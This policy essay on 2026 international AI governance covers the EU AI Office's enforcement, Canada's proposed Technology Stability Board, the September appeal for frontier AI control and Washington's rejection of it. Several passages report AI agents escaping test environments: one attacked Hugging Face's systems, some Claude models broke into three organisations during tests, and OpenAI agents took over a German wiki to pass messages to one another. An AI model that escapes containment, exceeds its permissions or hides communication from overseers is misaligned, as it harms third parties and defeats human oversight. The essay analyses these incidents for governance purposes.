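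Staffing was the AI Office's obvious weakness. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web counted 36 people in the enforcement unit just before the powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38. The first two figures probably cover mostly the same people, so even with the recruits the Office would have fewer than 80 safety staff, short of the 100 the Code's drafters had asked for. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise model makers by 2030. An office this small can read companies' documents and ask questions about them, but it would struggle to run its own evaluations of several frontier models a year, so it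 has to rely heavily on what the companies report.

### The agents that broke out

The EU's enforcement powers took effect within days of incidents that would test them. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. The Next Web called it the first documented case of its kind. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, EU officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public.

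On 24 August the AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

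The Commission sharpened its language in September. Regnier told reporters on the 11th that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

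Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, probably because the Act binds companies that offer a model in the EU, and the agents did their damage during tests inside the companies. If a model has not been released anywhere, a company can argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission can reply that some duties start earlier, since a company must notify it on learning that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The purpose of the law also favours the Commission's reading, because the Code tells companies to guard against a model copying itself out of their systems, which could happen before the model is released.

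In a second OpenAI case, the company's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, but Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", which under the Code means fifteen days at most for a first report. The takeover may not have been serious enough to count, but if it was, the date of the report would show whether OpenAI filed it in time.

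### Does the AI Act burden American companies?

The American complaint has some basis in fact. The Act's strictest duties fall mainly on American developers, and a fine can take a share of their revenue from outside Europe. Since June they have also had to satisfy two governments with different concerns. Each additional body that examines a model like Mythos, or reads a detailed account of its weaknesses, is another possible source of leaks. This security argument is stronger than the older one about paperwork, and Washington could make it in good faith.

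The EU replies that the threshold is based on computing power, regardless of a developer's nationality. The August requests support this, since they also went to companies in Europe and Asia. Most of the largest American developers had also signed the Code voluntarily. The extra work may also be less than it looks. Anthropic promised the US government early access, independent tests of its safeguards and prompt reports of misuse, and the Act and the Code call for similar measures. A company that has prepared all this for CAISI has already done a good part of the work needed to meet the EU's requirements.

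The incidents also showed that a European duty to keep agents contained would protect American businesses as well as European ones, since Hugging Face is an American company based in New York. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States could regulate AI at home, as European countries do, without stifling competition, and that export controls will not stop frontier AI from spreading.

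The burden is hard to judge because, by early December, the AI Office's publicly known enforcement consisted only of requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, presumably because they feared the leaders might not. Still, the AI Office sent its first requests to American developers in the same month that Washington renewed its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes, so the threat did not stop enforcement from starting.

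## Canada and the call for an international AI safety body

In June 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, one of the clearest concessions by any American ally. Canada also moved toward a lighter AI policy that year, but mostly for its own reasons. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney backed an international body to test AI models before their release, an idea Trump opposed outright.

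### What Washington forced and what Ottawa chose

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022. The bill would have put duties on "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the criteria for high impact to later regulations. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and in late 2023 ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. Critics complained that the bill was vague and that officials had drafted it without consulting the public. David Lametti, a former justice minister who now represents Canada at the UN, described the bill as "edging more towards the European model" in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

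The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament and announced his resignation. The suspension also ended a bill on online harms, the nearest Canadian counterpart to the EU's Digital Services Act. Trump took office two weeks later. His earlier threat of tariffs had deepened the crisis in Trudeau's government, as the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, resigned in December partly over how to respond to it. But the threat was about migration and drugs, so American pressure contributed at most unintentionally to the loss of either bill.

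In 2024, Canada enacted a 3% digital services tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, retroactive to 2022. The Parliamentary Budget Officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The Biden administration started a formal dispute over the tax under the North American trade agreement. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump ended all trade talks with Canada and promised new tariffs within a week. Late on 29 June, the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax so that the talks could resume.

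Ottawa had defended the tax until that weekend, then said it was dropping it to restart the talks, so there is little doubt about the cause. It got little in return. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement. In November 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations still described the trade war as "ongoing".

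Canada's lighter approach to AI began in May 2025, when Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as the country's first minister for AI. Solomon said the following month that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and would not bring back the old bill wholesale. He also noted that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. That remark shows one way American policy influenced Canada without any American demand, since a country of about 40 million people has good reason to hesitate before regulating a global industry alone.

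The Canadian government published its new strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Canada's approach now has three parts: computing capacity under Canadian control, laws against specific harms, and coalitions with other countries on particular issues. Critics objected that the strategy was largely voluntary and put nobody in charge of coordinating national security across it. Lametti said Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border", meaning the largest American cloud companies. That will be hard to achieve, since Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the government has committed C$2 billion to computing.

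Canada continued its AI safety work. Its AI Safety Institute received C$50 million in the strategy. BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Solomon also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is trustworthy by design. Canada had dropped a tax on American companies under duress, but its research on AI risks doesn't seem to have faced comparable pressure.

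### The Technology Stability Board

In mid-September 2026, during a week of public alarm about AI, Carney proposed an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of several large developers were asking governments to act. Solomon said on 22 September that the body would evaluate models before companies released them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had discussed it with his G7 counterparts that day and with other G20 countries the previous Friday.

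Carney knows the model well because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU to look for dangers to the financial system, agree on common rules, and check whether each member has adopted them. The board was not established by treaty and cannot fine banks. Every year it names the thirty or so banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital.

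This model has clear advantages for AI. Governments could set up such a board quickly because parliaments would not have to ratify it, and a few developers could get special attention, as the largest banks do. A country could also join without giving an international body any legal power, which should address part of the American complaint about "centralized control".

Solomon's version of the Financial Stability Board would go beyond the original, which leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors who have had legal powers and trained inspectors for decades. A board that tested AI models itself would need engineers, computing power and access to unreleased products. If it left the testing to its members, most of them, including Canada, would have no law to enforce its findings. Canada's delegate could therefore vote for a testing standard that no Canadian authority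 had the power to impose on a developer.

Carney's proposal also omits the circumstances that made the financial board possible. In 2009 the United States was at the centre of the crisis and wanted common rules. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The escapes of AI agents that summer, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, were serious enough to move Carney and others, but they did not have the same effect on Trump.

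One of the clearest endorsements of the board by name came from outside government. According to Uuk, three AI safety groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to back it in an open letter in November. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties in the AI Act depend on what companies declare.

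Canadian ministers varied in how hard they pushed. When a reporter asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about the country's domestic work instead. By 3 December he was more insistent. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something needed to be set up very quickly because the matter was urgent. The G7 calendar may have added to the urgency, since the United States is due to take over the presidency in 2027 and could leave the board off the agenda.

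### The September statement

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had started gathering support for a joint appeal at about the same time. To explain why, he argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. When Støre texted Carney about the plan, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal.

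Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They addressed three groups:

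1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
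3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

The appeal goes well beyond the New Delhi declaration of seven months earlier, but its first demand has a gap. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, which only governments can impose, but did not promise to pass laws. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the appeal less than a year after his government had abandoned guardrails that would have required testing. The third demand is also cautious, since UN members need only "explore" the institution.

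Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission had signed the appeal at its launch. The countries included Finland, Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the appeal a day later with 21 countries. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea was not on the launch list either.

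The international network of AI institutes split evenly over the appeal at its launch. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported it, while Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's 27 governments, only eight of which had signed for themselves.

Fear of Washington may partly explain the absences, since Britain, Japan and South Korea had each signed a technology memorandum with the Trump administration the previous autumn. But the United Arab Emirates, which has a close AI partnership with Washington, signed the call anyway. So did eleven NATO members, including Estonia and Latvia, which border Russia and have more to fear than Britain from losing American protection.

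Britain and France were working on the problem in other ways. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His hope of bringing Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, into the same talks gave him a reason to stay off a list that one of them was attacking. France had asked the Security Council that week to discuss AI and security, and Macron had talked to Carney about regulation on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland. This doesn't rule out American pressure, but it makes indifference to safety an unlikely reason for either government to stay off the list.

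### Washington's answer

Trump replied at the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His officials had taken the same position at the UN a year earlier and had voted against its scientific panel in February. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trump also dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

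A week after the speech, on 29 September, the heads of companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a pledge at the White House to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge had no legal force, whereas the EU can fine the same companies for breaking its rules. Executives linked to Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown in AI development, while Nvidia's chief executive wanted to continue at full speed, so a pledge that all three companies would sign was probably not very demanding.

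The pledge is still hard to reconcile with Trump's use of the word "hoax", since a president who thought there was nothing to control would not need such a promise from companies. Perhaps he only meant that AI will not wipe out humanity, which is consistent with the concern about hackers in his June order. The pledge may also have been a way to respond to public alarm without accepting a law or a foreign inspector.

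American officials and their critics have given several reasons for the refusal, including sovereignty, the theme of Trump's speech. The sovereignty objection has some force against a body that could give orders to American companies, but much less against the arrangement the appeal describes, in which states would set standards together and meet when a threshold is crossed.

Another reason is innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged this objection in the autumn and answered that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. Her answer is plausible for products that people can refuse to use, but it doesn't really address the American worry that tests and approvals would delay the next model.

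The rivalry with China is the most serious reason. Støre summarised Trump's view as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." If American laboratories accepted limits and Chinese ones secretly did not, the United States could lose its lead and gain no safety. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China says it is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That weakens any claim that talks are pointless. But a government can support oversight in principle and then obstruct inspectors, so the main question is whether outsiders could verify what a laboratory is doing.

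In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the frontier deliberately. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask it to slow down. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The US refusal looks weakest here, because research on verification would not commit the United States to anything and would be just as useful if the Chinese government cheated.

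The administration also cannot easily say that it is protecting its companies from an unwanted burden, because the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation by mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three supported independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role. American leadership would suit American companies, but the three leaders' support for such a body also suggests that they would accept more than a pledge.

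### After the November midterms

The EU saw an opportunity when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels was renewing its push for a global agreement in the hope that a weaker Trump and a backlash against technology companies would help. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

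The EU has its own interest in an agreement. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten their own rules, because doing so would put the EU at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage if other countries did not follow. A global agreement would reduce that disadvantage and make the AI Act harder to portray as an attack on American companies.

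But Congress can do only part of what von der Leyen hopes for. It could require AI tests in the United States, pay for more of them, and question officials in public, but Trump can veto its bills. The president also conducts foreign policy, and a treaty can take effect for the United States only if he agrees to it and two-thirds of the Senate approve. The election may make American rules on AI more likely, but allies must still negotiate with Trump's administration.

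Carney met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November, and by the Canadian account they agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the account names no coordinating body or timetable. The next day Carney told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the absence of global governance was "an enormous risk". He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, a smaller first step than a board that tests models.

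Other governments and the UN continued to pursue the idea. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to work together on AI security, international governance and other subjects in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 23 November UN secretary-general António Guterres told an AI safety summit in Barbados that member states should establish a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

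By early December the Trump administration had given no public sign of accepting an international body. Its most promising move was towards China. In September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). An understanding between the two governments could do more for safety than a board of middle-sized countries, because they have authority over most of the leading developers. It could also leave US allies with no say in its terms.

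### Could the body work without the United States?

The answer differs for each of the tasks that Carney, Solomon and the September signatories had in mind.

| Task | Prospects without American participation |
|---|---|
| Agree on standards and test methods | Good, though American developers could ignore them |
| Share reports of incidents | Fair, because EU law already obliges companies to report serious ones |
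| Test models before release | Poor, unless companies agree or a member's law gives access |
| Call states together at a capability threshold | Easy to arrange, but the government best able to restrain an American developer would be absent |

The members' main source of power would be their markets, since they could refuse to let a company sell a model until it passed the board's tests. The EU's experience suggests that this can work. Most large American developers signed its Code of Practice, and none of the biggest left the European market over it. If Canada, Australia and others adopted the same tests, a developer would have only one set to pass, which would be cheaper than a different procedure in each country.

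Market power is limited here because Washington could forbid a company to share a model, as it had done to Anthropic in June, and because sales rules apply only to models that a company wants to sell. The agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test inside OpenAI, so a check before release would have come too late. Preventing such accidents requires rules about how developers run their laboratories, most of which are in the United States or China.

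Supporters of going ahead anyway can point to the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which countries negotiated in Oslo and signed in Ottawa in 1997 without the United States, China or Russia. Most of the world joined, and the ban influenced some governments that did not. But many members of that treaty had stockpiles to destroy, while the September signatories have hardly any frontier models to restrain. The absences have also weakened the treaty, as Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI appeal, have withdrawn from it because they fear Russia.

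Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. Any agreement to restrain the most capable models would need both countries, but that is a poor reason to do nothing until they join. The Financial Stability Board grew out of a smaller forum that the G7 set up in 1999, so in 2009 the G20 could enlarge an existing organisation instead of creating one during a crisis. The precedent is imperfect because the United States belonged to that forum from the start. Even without the United States, though, a modest AI safety board could train evaluators, agree on what counts as a serious incident and work on verification, all of which a later American government could use.

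The board's members would have to resist certifying models they had not been able to examine properly. A weak board could be useful if it admitted its limits, but if it approved models based on companies' own reports, governments might wrongly believe that someone was checking them.
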